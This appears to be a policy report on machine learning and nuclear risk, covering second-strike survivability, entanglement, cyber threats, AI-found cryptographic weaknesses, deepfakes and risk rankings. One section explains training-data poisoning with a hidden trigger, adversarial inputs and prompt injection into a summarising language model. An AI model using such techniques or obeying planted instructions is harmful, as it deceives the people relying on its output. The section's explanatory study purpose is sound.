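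*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most developed case against this confidence. Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because they cost too much, and that much of the cost of satellites, drones and interceptors is engineering and office work that AI could do. By the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI might build them for a tenth of today's price. A defender whose interceptors cost $10 million each would lose a race against missiles that cost $1 million, but would win it if each interceptor cost $100,000.

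The argument is strongest for missile defence and radar satellites, where more equipment clearly helps. It is weaker for submarines. Pimpale suggests detecting them by their wakes and with lasers from space, then following them with drones. But adding more cheap radars does not help if a submarine leaves no wake, and Pimpale accepts that the lasers need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres down. Nets and decoys are also cheap, so the defender does not need advanced AI to keep up.

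The scenario also requires a lead that lasts for years while the leader builds thousands of satellites and drones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country could keep such a lead, since rivals can copy or steal its models. If a lead did last, the weaker side would see the satellites going up and have time to add weapons or hide them better. It could also look for other ways to deliver a bomb, and Winter-Levy suggested that states might smuggle nuclear devices into enemy territory in advance, as Ukraine did with its drones.

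The case for survivability is therefore strong for the United States, Russia and increasingly China over the next decade or so, though nobody can rule out a sudden advance in sensing. SIPRI is less confident about India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have smaller and less varied forces. With 20 launchers instead of 100, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the chance of losing them all from 12 to 82 per cent. States with so few launchers have the most reason to fear better surveillance, and they also have the least time to check whether that fear is justified.

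## Indirect effects: shared networks, cyber attacks and false information

If an enemy damages the satellites and networks that detect an attack and carry orders, a state can lose confidence in its second-strike capability even when all its launchers are safe. Many of these satellites and networks also serve conventional forces, which gives an enemy reason to attack them in a conventional war. This overlap is called entanglement. Acton, Li and Zhao use the term more broadly in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), to include the threat that conventional weapons pose to nuclear forces.

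### A satellite lost in a conventional war

Acton and his co-authors sketch a case in which China or Russia attacks US early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American defences. With some details filled in, the case might run as follows:

1. China and the United States are fighting a conventional war in the western Pacific. US infrared satellites detect the Chinese missiles fired at an American air base, and interceptors near the base shoot many of them down.
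2. Chinese commanders disable one of the satellites so that more missiles will reach the base. They have no plan to use nuclear weapons.
3. The same satellite watches for nuclear missiles aimed at American cities. US officers have lost part of their view of China's silos, which is what an enemy preparing a nuclear attack would want.
4. US leaders wrongly conclude that such an attack may be close. Acton and colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning".
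5. The United States bombs China's anti-satellite weapons, deeper inside the country than it has struck before, and threatens nuclear retaliation. China disperses its mobile nuclear missiles to protect them, and US leaders take this as further evidence of an attack.

US leaders might escalate even if they do not expect a nuclear attack soon. US strategy includes limiting damage in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting any that are launched, which requires very good sensors. Each lost satellite makes this harder, so leaders may feel they have to act while they still can. Acton and colleagues call this the "damage-limitation window".

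Russia and China both worry that a US attack could disarm them. If the United States disabled Russia's warning satellites, Russia might begin its launch sequence so it could fire at very short notice if its radars also failed or detected an attack.

Good evidence supports parts of the Chinese case, but the later steps are conjecture. The Mitchell Institute (2022), a US think tank that studies air and space power, reported that China and Russia were fielding weapons able to degrade or destroy American warning satellites, which follow predictable orbits and lack sufficient defences.

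| Link in the case | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The satellite serves nuclear and conventional missions | The United States openly acknowledges this |
| A rival has the means to disable it | The Mitchell Institute's account of Chinese and Russian weapons |
| A rival would attack it in a conventional war | Acton and colleagues' reading of military plans |
| The owner takes the loss for nuclear preparation | Conjecture; no wartime attack of this kind is publicly known |
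| The owner responds with threats or deeper strikes | Partly official: a 2018 US policy review threatened nuclear use over attacks on such systems |

US officers also have procedures for when they lose a satellite. The Nautilus Institute essay *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3*, on Strategic Command's warning rules, describes outage reports and backup modes for a catastrophic failure. These make panic less likely, but officers cannot learn from them why an enemy attacked. Brian Sidari, a US Space Force general, named unintended escalation as one of his biggest concerns and said that "in space not everybody can see it", according to The Washington Times (2025).

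The loss of the satellite should alarm US leaders less if it would often happen in a purely conventional war. Suppose that, before the loss, they put the chance of a coming nuclear attack at 1 per cent, and that an enemy preparing one would certainly disable the satellite. If an enemy with only conventional aims would disable it one time in 20, the loss should raise the leaders' estimate to about 17 per cent, but only to about 2 per cent if such an enemy would do so half the time.

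This arithmetic supports teaching leaders in peacetime that an attack on a shared satellite may have a conventional motive, which is the simplest remedy according to *For Better or For Worse* (Acton, 2019). States could also build systems that keep working after losing some of their parts. Separating nuclear from conventional systems would go further, but Russia might find it too expensive, and China may want an enemy to worry that attacking its conventional forces could also hit its nuclear ones.

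### More attacks and more reasons to attack

In a 2019 essay, Acton attributes the growing risk to better conventional weapons, greater reliance on shared systems, fewer backups since the Cold War, and war plans that include attacks on command systems. He does not discuss machine learning, but it could strengthen at least two of these trends by making attacks easier and by giving conventional forces more use for nuclear warning systems.

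Machine learning probably adds little to a physical attack on a warning satellite, because the attacker already knows the satellite's orbit. It could help more with cyber attacks on the ground stations and networks that handle satellite data. States without anti-satellite missiles may also be able to carry out such attacks.

Machine learning may also make conventional forces rely more on nuclear warning satellites, an effect that is easier to overlook. A model that detects fainter heat sources may reduce false nuclear alarms, but it may also let the same satellite track shorter-range conventional missiles, which gives the enemy a new reason to disable it. Acton warned in 2019 that better warning technology could have this effect. New types of weapons can have it too. Ground radars would have trouble detecting long-range hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, so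 warning satellites would probably be the best means of detecting their launch.

China may be moving in this direction. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China's armed forces probably want to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft for air and missile defence, not to support a nuclear launch. Chinese experts are also optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones by combining data from different sensors. Jamestown thinks this could undermine the practice of requiring separate confirmation from two kinds of sensor.

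### Cheaper flaws and isolated networks

An intruder who wants to damage a nuclear network through its software needs a flaw, a way to reach it and an understanding of what the software controls. Language models have made flaws much easier to find. The strongest models can also exploit them without human help, as Anthropic reported of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Allied intelligence agencies had warned that AI-driven attacks on advanced systems might be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

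None of these statements concerned nuclear networks. Armed forces generally keep their most sensitive networks apart from the internet, so an intruder who finds a flaw must still reach it, and must also understand the system well enough to cause harm. Suppose the chance of finding a usable flaw rises from 10 to 90 per cent, while the chance of reaching it stays at 5 per cent and the chance of understanding the system stays at 10 per cent. The chance of success then rises ninefold, but only from 0.05 to 0.45 per cent. Isolated systems can still be attacked, as when Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet.

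An intrusion could also cause escalation without damaging anything. Acton and colleagues point out that a network's owner may mistake code written only to collect intelligence for code written to disable the system. This mistake would become more likely if intrusions were easier to carry out, or if better defensive software found spying code that analysts used to miss.

*Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a SIPRI paper (Wan 2026), describes the real cyber attacks closest to this chain of events. One attack, probably meant to cut the Ukrainian military's communications, hit the Viasat satellite network as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Other cyber operations during the war affected satellite infrastructure and triggered false missile alarms. Wan does not attribute these incidents to machine learning or report that the alarms came from nuclear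 warning systems. The paper suggests that similar incidents between two nuclear-armed states could bring nuclear retaliation, but this is conjecture.

### Defenders with the same tools

A network's owner can use the same models to find its flaws before attackers do. In August 2026, technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic predicted that AI attacks would become more frequent and more complicated, but wrote that defenders had a "window" to fix weaknesses that had built up over years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

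How much this helps depends partly on whether attackers find the same flaws. Suppose a network has 50 serious flaws, and the owner and an attacker each find 95 per cent of them. If their discoveries are independent, the attacker has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw the owner missed. If both use the same model and it finds the same flaws for each of them, the attacker finds only flaws the owner has already had a chance to fix.

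The owner of a network still has to repair its flaws before an attacker gets in. Certification may slow repairs to nuclear systems, and an owner who skips it to save time could introduce new faults. Defence ministries publish too little to show whether models have so far helped attackers or defenders more in nuclear networks.

### Corrupted data and crafted inputs

Attackers can also target a machine learning model itself by corrupting the examples it learns from. Suppose someone adds a few hundred pictures of missile launchers to a training set, each with the same painted stripe and the label "lorry". The model may learn that the stripe means "lorry" and still recognise launchers without it. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem unless they happened to include a striped launcher.

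An attacker can also craft an input that the finished model will misread, without altering the training data. Tiny changes can be enough, as a simplified model shows. Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total of −2.5 corresponds to an 8 per cent chance that the picture shows a missile. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 5 per cent of its range, always in the direction that raises the total. Each change adds only 0.0005, but together they add 5, and the model's estimate rises to 92 per cent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.05.

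Real neural networks are more complicated, but researchers have fooled many of them in this way. Language models have a related weakness, because they can follow instructions hidden in a document they are summarising. If a model drafted an intelligence report from such documents, the report could leave out whatever the attacker wanted to hide.

Misleading a nuclear warning model would be much harder than misleading a photo classifier in a laboratory. The attacker would have to alter what an infrared satellite detects or break into the network that carries its data, and would probably know little about the model. No attack on a learned model in a nuclear warning system is publicly known, and it is uncertain whether any state relies on such a model. The best safeguard against an attack, as against ordinary errors, is a second sensor that does not depend on the same model.

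### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Command networks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. For nuclear orders, proof of origin matters more than secrecy, because a forged launch order is more dangerous than a real one that the enemy can read.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately exposed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods used online. Unlike ordinary programming errors, these affect the methods themselves, however carefully engineers write the code. The companies support replacing the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards for post-quantum cryptography use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

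The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. They brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The US signals intelligence agency (the NSA) and two other US bodies had already said in a joint statement on 2 December that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

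This notice covers "national security systems", which include military command and control and weapons equipment, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The description is broad enough to include nuclear command networks, but it does not show that any of them uses a weakened algorithm. Neither the companies nor the US and British governments have said that nuclear systems are affected. Governments also protect some secret communications with unpublished algorithms.

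Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That should reassure bank customers more than operators of nuclear networks, because nuclear networks must withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services.

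CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment. The NSA asked for a faster changeover, but the British centre kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems change over by about the end of 2030 and the rest by 2035.

Replacement could be slow for military equipment as well. The NSA warned that some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A warning satellite in orbit would be a problem if it used an affected algorithm in equipment that engineers could not change remotely.

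Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Experts said it fell far short of breaking either standard.

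The NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argue that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway, and that early research gives defenders time to act. This argument is strongest if the owners of affected systems can replace their cryptography before an adversary finds the same weakness.

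Such a weakness could lead to a nuclear crisis if a government came to believe that an enemy could read or forge its orders. The government might then give field commanders more authority in advance, so that they would not have to wait for a message they could not trust. This scenario is conjecture. Only the discovery of the weaknesses and the decision to replace some of the affected cryptography are on public record.

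### Forged media between India and Pakistan

Forged video, images and sound made with machine learning can also mislead governments without any intrusion into their networks. One documented case is the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed states. According to Wan, AI-generated content contributed to false stories about captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets, and mainstream media on both sides broadcast them.

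General Anil Chauhan, the chief of India's Defence Staff, said that countering false reports had taken up about 15 per cent of the armed forces' time during the operation. Wan thinks the disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict and possibly led to a direct nuclear confrontation. There is no public evidence that a forgery changed either country's decisions about nuclear weapons, and the fighting stopped after four days.

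A forgery aimed at the public could make a war harder to end. If people believe their army has captured a city, a ceasefire on the old border looks like surrender. If they believe the enemy has destroyed one of their cities, they may demand revenge before the government can show that the city is still standing. Even leaders who know the truth might feel unable to back down.

A forgery aimed at leaders would have to pass more checks. A president with seven minutes to respond to a missile alarm would depend on satellites and radars, and a fake video on social media could not by itself produce a radar track. The video could matter more in the days before an alarm, by persuading officials that the enemy intended to attack. They would then be more likely to believe a false warning from a sensor. The forger could be a third state or a private group, either of which might want the war to grow.

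Once officials expect forgeries, they may also reject genuine messages. Suppose a president announces on video that a strike on an enemy missile base was a mistake and that the attacks will stop. If the enemy government takes half a day to authenticate the video, it may retaliate in the meantime. A direct line between the two governments would let them confirm the message much sooner, if both had agreed beforehand how to use it and still trusted its cryptography.

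## How analysts rank the categories

Analysts agree more on which nuclear risks come from machine learning than on how to rank them. Few publish a formal ranking. Most show their priorities by what they study, which use they call extreme, or where they would put safeguards first.

### What practitioners told a 2026 survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. An optional section on nuclear weapons received 42 responses, mostly from specialists in defence or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

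Half of the 42 respondents thought that the risks of putting current or near-term AI into NC3 outweighed the benefits, 21 per cent took a positive view, and the rest were neutral or had mixed feelings. When the respondents ranked the AI-related risks to nuclear weapon systems, 62 per cent put faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. Lack of transparency was in the top three for 52 per cent.

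The gap between 62 and 52 per cent is only about four respondents, and even a random sample of 42 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The published results also describe the first item as faulty "recommendations" in one place and faulty "strategic warning" in another, so they don't show whether respondents worried more about missile warning or advice to leaders.

The full group had a different priority when asked about military AI in general. Of these respondents, 62 per cent put operations speeding up beyond commanders' control among their top three concerns. If this happened in a conventional war, it would affect nuclear risk indirectly. The nuclear question was about nuclear weapon systems, which steered respondents towards direct effects, so the survey cannot show whether they consider direct or indirect effects more dangerous.

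Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and referrals. They acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who already think AI is an important policy issue. All the participants were based in the United States, and practitioners in Pakistan or China might well rank the categories differently.

No survey appears to have asked experts for the probability of nuclear war by each route. The nearest figure comes from a survey in which 26 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, which could include an engineered pandemic as well as a nuclear war. There is reason for caution about such numbers, because 17 respondents gave dates in an impossible order when asked for the years by which advanced AI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving.

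### Putting nuclear command first

Analysts who rank NC3 first do so mainly because of how severe the harm could be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants thought AI might pose less risk in weapons research but could pose extreme risks when used to support nuclear decisions, where an error might lead to a global catastrophe. They did not vote, and they did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons more or less dangerous overall.

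Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT and a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, compares uses within nuclear command in a paper for the roundtable. Long puts maintenance, logistics and message routing at the safer end, with war planning fairly close to them. He puts software that reassigns missiles to new targets during an attack near the risky end, and an AI that decides by itself to launch at the extreme.

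Long considers the risk of an AI false alarm in missile warning "likely modest" compared with the risk from existing software. Long is assessing the risk AI would add, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the survey's greater concern. Suppose a warning system has a 2 per cent chance each year of a serious false alarm, and AI raises it to 2.1 per cent. An analyst ranking by total risk would still put missile warning near the top, but one ranking by added risk would put it much lower.

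Advice to leaders is harder to rank because a tool's role can expand in small steps. Long gives the example of the binder of reference material that US presidents have for nuclear decisions. An aide could put its pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then suggestions of what else to look up, and finally recommended actions with their pros and cons. Each step seems reasonable, and each probably adds risk. A tool approved as a reference could end up recommending actions without another review, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "function creep".

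### Putting non-nuclear uses first

Analysts who emphasise conventional weapons and surveillance can point out that nuclear operations come low on the Pentagon's list of uses for AI, as Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks. Scharre and Depp were describing priorities rather than ranking dangers, but if most new software goes into conventional forces, most new opportunities for error will be there too, at least for the next few years.

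SIPRI has also given much of its attention to non-nuclear systems. Su and colleagues point out that AI-enabled conventional weapons may appeal to states with little money or advanced technology, including states without nuclear weapons. More governments could therefore set off a nuclear crisis with such weapons than could misuse AI in NC3.

Part of this route to escalation has already occurred. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian strategic bombers, early-warning radars and warning aircraft in 2024 and 2025. No publicly known alarm from a learned warning model has come as close to causing a nuclear response as these strikes did. But Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is evidence against assuming that a strike on nuclear forces will usually lead to nuclear war.

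Sethi names four ways in which AI could weaken deterrence, without ranking them:

- It could make states fear for the survival of their second-strike forces.
- It could make them doubt that NC3 will work, for example if an enemy can break its encryption.
- It could leave leaders less time to decide.
- It could inflate a government's belief that its opponent is able to win.

None of the four requires a state to put machine learning in its own nuclear forces. On the third, Sethi notes that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

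The fourth draws on a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who argued that AI may be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty", not because it works too well. Ranking risks by technical feasibility would put submarine tracking fairly low, since the physics is unfavourable. By Geist and Lohn's reasoning, it could still come near the top, because a government cannot be sure what its rival has achieved.

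### Horowitz on confidence and trust

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, focuses more on what makes any of the categories dangerous than on their order. Horowitz argues that the deciding factor is a state's confidence in its second-strike capability. A government that is sure it could retaliate gains little from faster but less reliable software. One that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept the lower reliability in return for speed. On this argument, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States.

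Horowitz also argues that psychology and the habits of organisations will matter more than the technology itself, and describes three stages in how people learn to trust a new tool. With a missile-warning model, officers might at first trust it too much and miss its errors. After some failures, they might trust it too little and disregard a correct finding that an alarm was false. With experience, their trust would match its performance. A model could therefore be most dangerous when it is new and popular. Horowitz suggests that trusting a missile-warning model slightly too little might even be useful, because it would guard against automation bias.

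The Soviet Union fits the argument about second strikes poorly. It had thousands of warheads and missile submarines, yet it built Perimeter, the semi-automated system for retaliation. Long argues that Soviet leaders would not delegate launch authority to officers in advance because the country lacked a clear line of succession and trust between political leaders and the military. Horowitz similarly argues that autocratic leaders in general may prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey.

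Confidence therefore has to include trust in the people who would carry out the order, as well as the number of weapons that would survive. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because whenever a state automates its forces, an observer can conclude that it lacked confidence. A fair test would have to measure confidence before the state automates. Horowitz accepts that AI is too new in nuclear forces to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect.

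### How one criterion can reverse the order

An example with invented numbers shows how much a ranking depends on what it counts. Suppose a false missile warning has a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting an all-out nuclear war that kills 100 million people, and a mistaken conventional strike has a one in 1,000 chance each year of leading to a limited nuclear attack that kills one million. Each of the last three rows of the table changes one assumption in the second row.

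| What the ranking counts | False warning | Mistaken strike | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | Mistaken strike |
| Likelihood and severity | 10,000 expected deaths a year | 1,000 expected deaths a year | False warning |
| Safeguards: an independent sensor stops 99% of false warnings | 100 | 1,000 | Mistaken strike |
| Timing: the next ten years only, with no learned warning model in use until later | 0 | 1,000 | Mistaken strike |
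| Further escalation: one limited attack in five grows into all-out war | 10,000 | 20,800 | Mistaken strike |

The last row shows why severity alone is a weak argument for ranking NC3 first. If more than about one in 11 limited attacks escalated to all-out war, the mistaken strike would be the greater danger even if safeguards and timing stayed the same. Nobody has data on that proportion, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war.

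A problem can rank higher or lower depending on whether a rival can see it. A rival cannot see a fault in another state's warning model, so the fault will not provoke it, but the rival also cannot point out the mistake before a launch. A strike on a missile launcher is visible at once and may provoke retaliation, but it also gives the two governments something specific to discuss. Software for tracking submarines is hidden, but rumours about it can spread. Strikes and tracking therefore rank above a faulty warning model for the risk of provocation, although the warning model is worse than a strike when the criterion is whether an outsider is likely to notice the error in time.

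### Large forces on alert and small forces off alert

The order also differs between countries, for example between one that has 400 land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes, as well as submarines at sea, and one that has 20 mobile launchers and stores their warheads elsewhere. The entries below are judgements about peacetime.

| Danger | Large force on alert | Small force off alert |
|---|---|---|
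| False missile warning | High, because crews could launch before anyone found the error | Low, because crews would first have to fit the warheads |
| Enemy software that finds launchers | Lower, because the submarines would probably survive | High, because an attacker has few targets to find |
| Mistaken strike that destroys six launchers | Moderate, because it removes 1.5% of the land-based missiles | High, because it removes 30% of the force |

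A crisis could quickly change the right-hand column. If the smaller state feared that its launchers had been found, it might attach its warheads and prepare to fire on warning. It would then face the danger of a false alarm while it still had few weapons and perhaps only one kind of sensor. Su and colleagues warn that a technological gap could push a state towards launch on warning. They also cite analysts who think India is already building the ability to do this, partly by sealing its Agni missiles in canisters, which lets crews keep the warheads attached.

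Some respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues feared a further step, in which a weaker state builds an AI-enabled "dead hand" that malfunctions. In that case, better surveillance, an indirect effect, would lead a frightened government to create a direct one. A ranking that treats the two categories as separate would understate the importance of surveillance.

Large nuclear powers have such worries too. In 2024 a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, argued for missiles on lorries because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. It proposed these rather than an automated launch system, which fits Horowitz's expectation that a state with a strong deterrent has safer options than automation, though a poorer state might not be able to afford them.

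### The case that AI could strengthen stability

Horowitz also gives reasons to expect little harm, or even a benefit. Armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of nuclear use, so both have reasons to reject unreliable software. Faster detection might give leaders more time. Uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out for months might also make a small arsenal harder to destroy, which would reduce the pressure to fire first, but they would have no crew to notice a mistake.

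Long suggests that software could also help states manage with fewer weapons. If a missile failed at launch, a program could quickly find another to cover its target, so planners would need fewer spares. But Long places this same use near the risky end because it lets software redesign an attack in progress.

Asked about benefits, survey respondents pointed to verifying arms control agreements more than to warfighting. Of those who answered the nuclear section, 59 per cent supported using AI for verification. Two states could use a model that counts missile launchers in satellite images to reassure each other that neither is cheating, but the same model could help one side target the other's launchers. States could limit that danger by agreeing to count launchers at declared bases on set dates, without tracking them afterwards.

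When asked about the United States and China, 54 per cent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation, 7 per cent expected it to reduce the risk, and 27 per cent were uncertain. The case that AI is stabilising is stronger for particular tools, such as software that detects faulty sensors, than for military AI as a whole. Anyone making the broader case would also have to show that better warning and verification outweigh the effects of faster targeting and better surveillance.

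### The case that politics and force posture matter more

Others doubt that AI itself matters so much, for good or ill. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, considers the claim that military AI will transform deterrence heavily hyped, especially by people in the AI industry. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in another paper for the February roundtable, argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis and other dangerous moments arose more from misperception, poor communication, bad incentives and organisational failures than from nuclear weapons themselves. Panda concludes that safety depends on the organisations that use AI as well as on the software.

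Sethi's more specific reason for restraint is that no attacker can be certain of destroying every enemy weapon, even with AI, and the remaining chance of retaliation preserves the foundation of deterrence. Pimpale disagrees and expects a large lead in AI to make disarming strikes affordable. Even if Sethi is right, a government that trusts its AI to prevent retaliation may make a huge miscalculation, as Sethi also warns.

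Force posture can matter more than any improvement in software. If the state with 400 missiles on alert gave up launch on warning, a false alarm could no longer cause it to fire them before it discovered the error, whether the alarm came from a learned model or a faulty chip. But an opponent's better surveillance could give the state a stronger reason to keep launch on warning.
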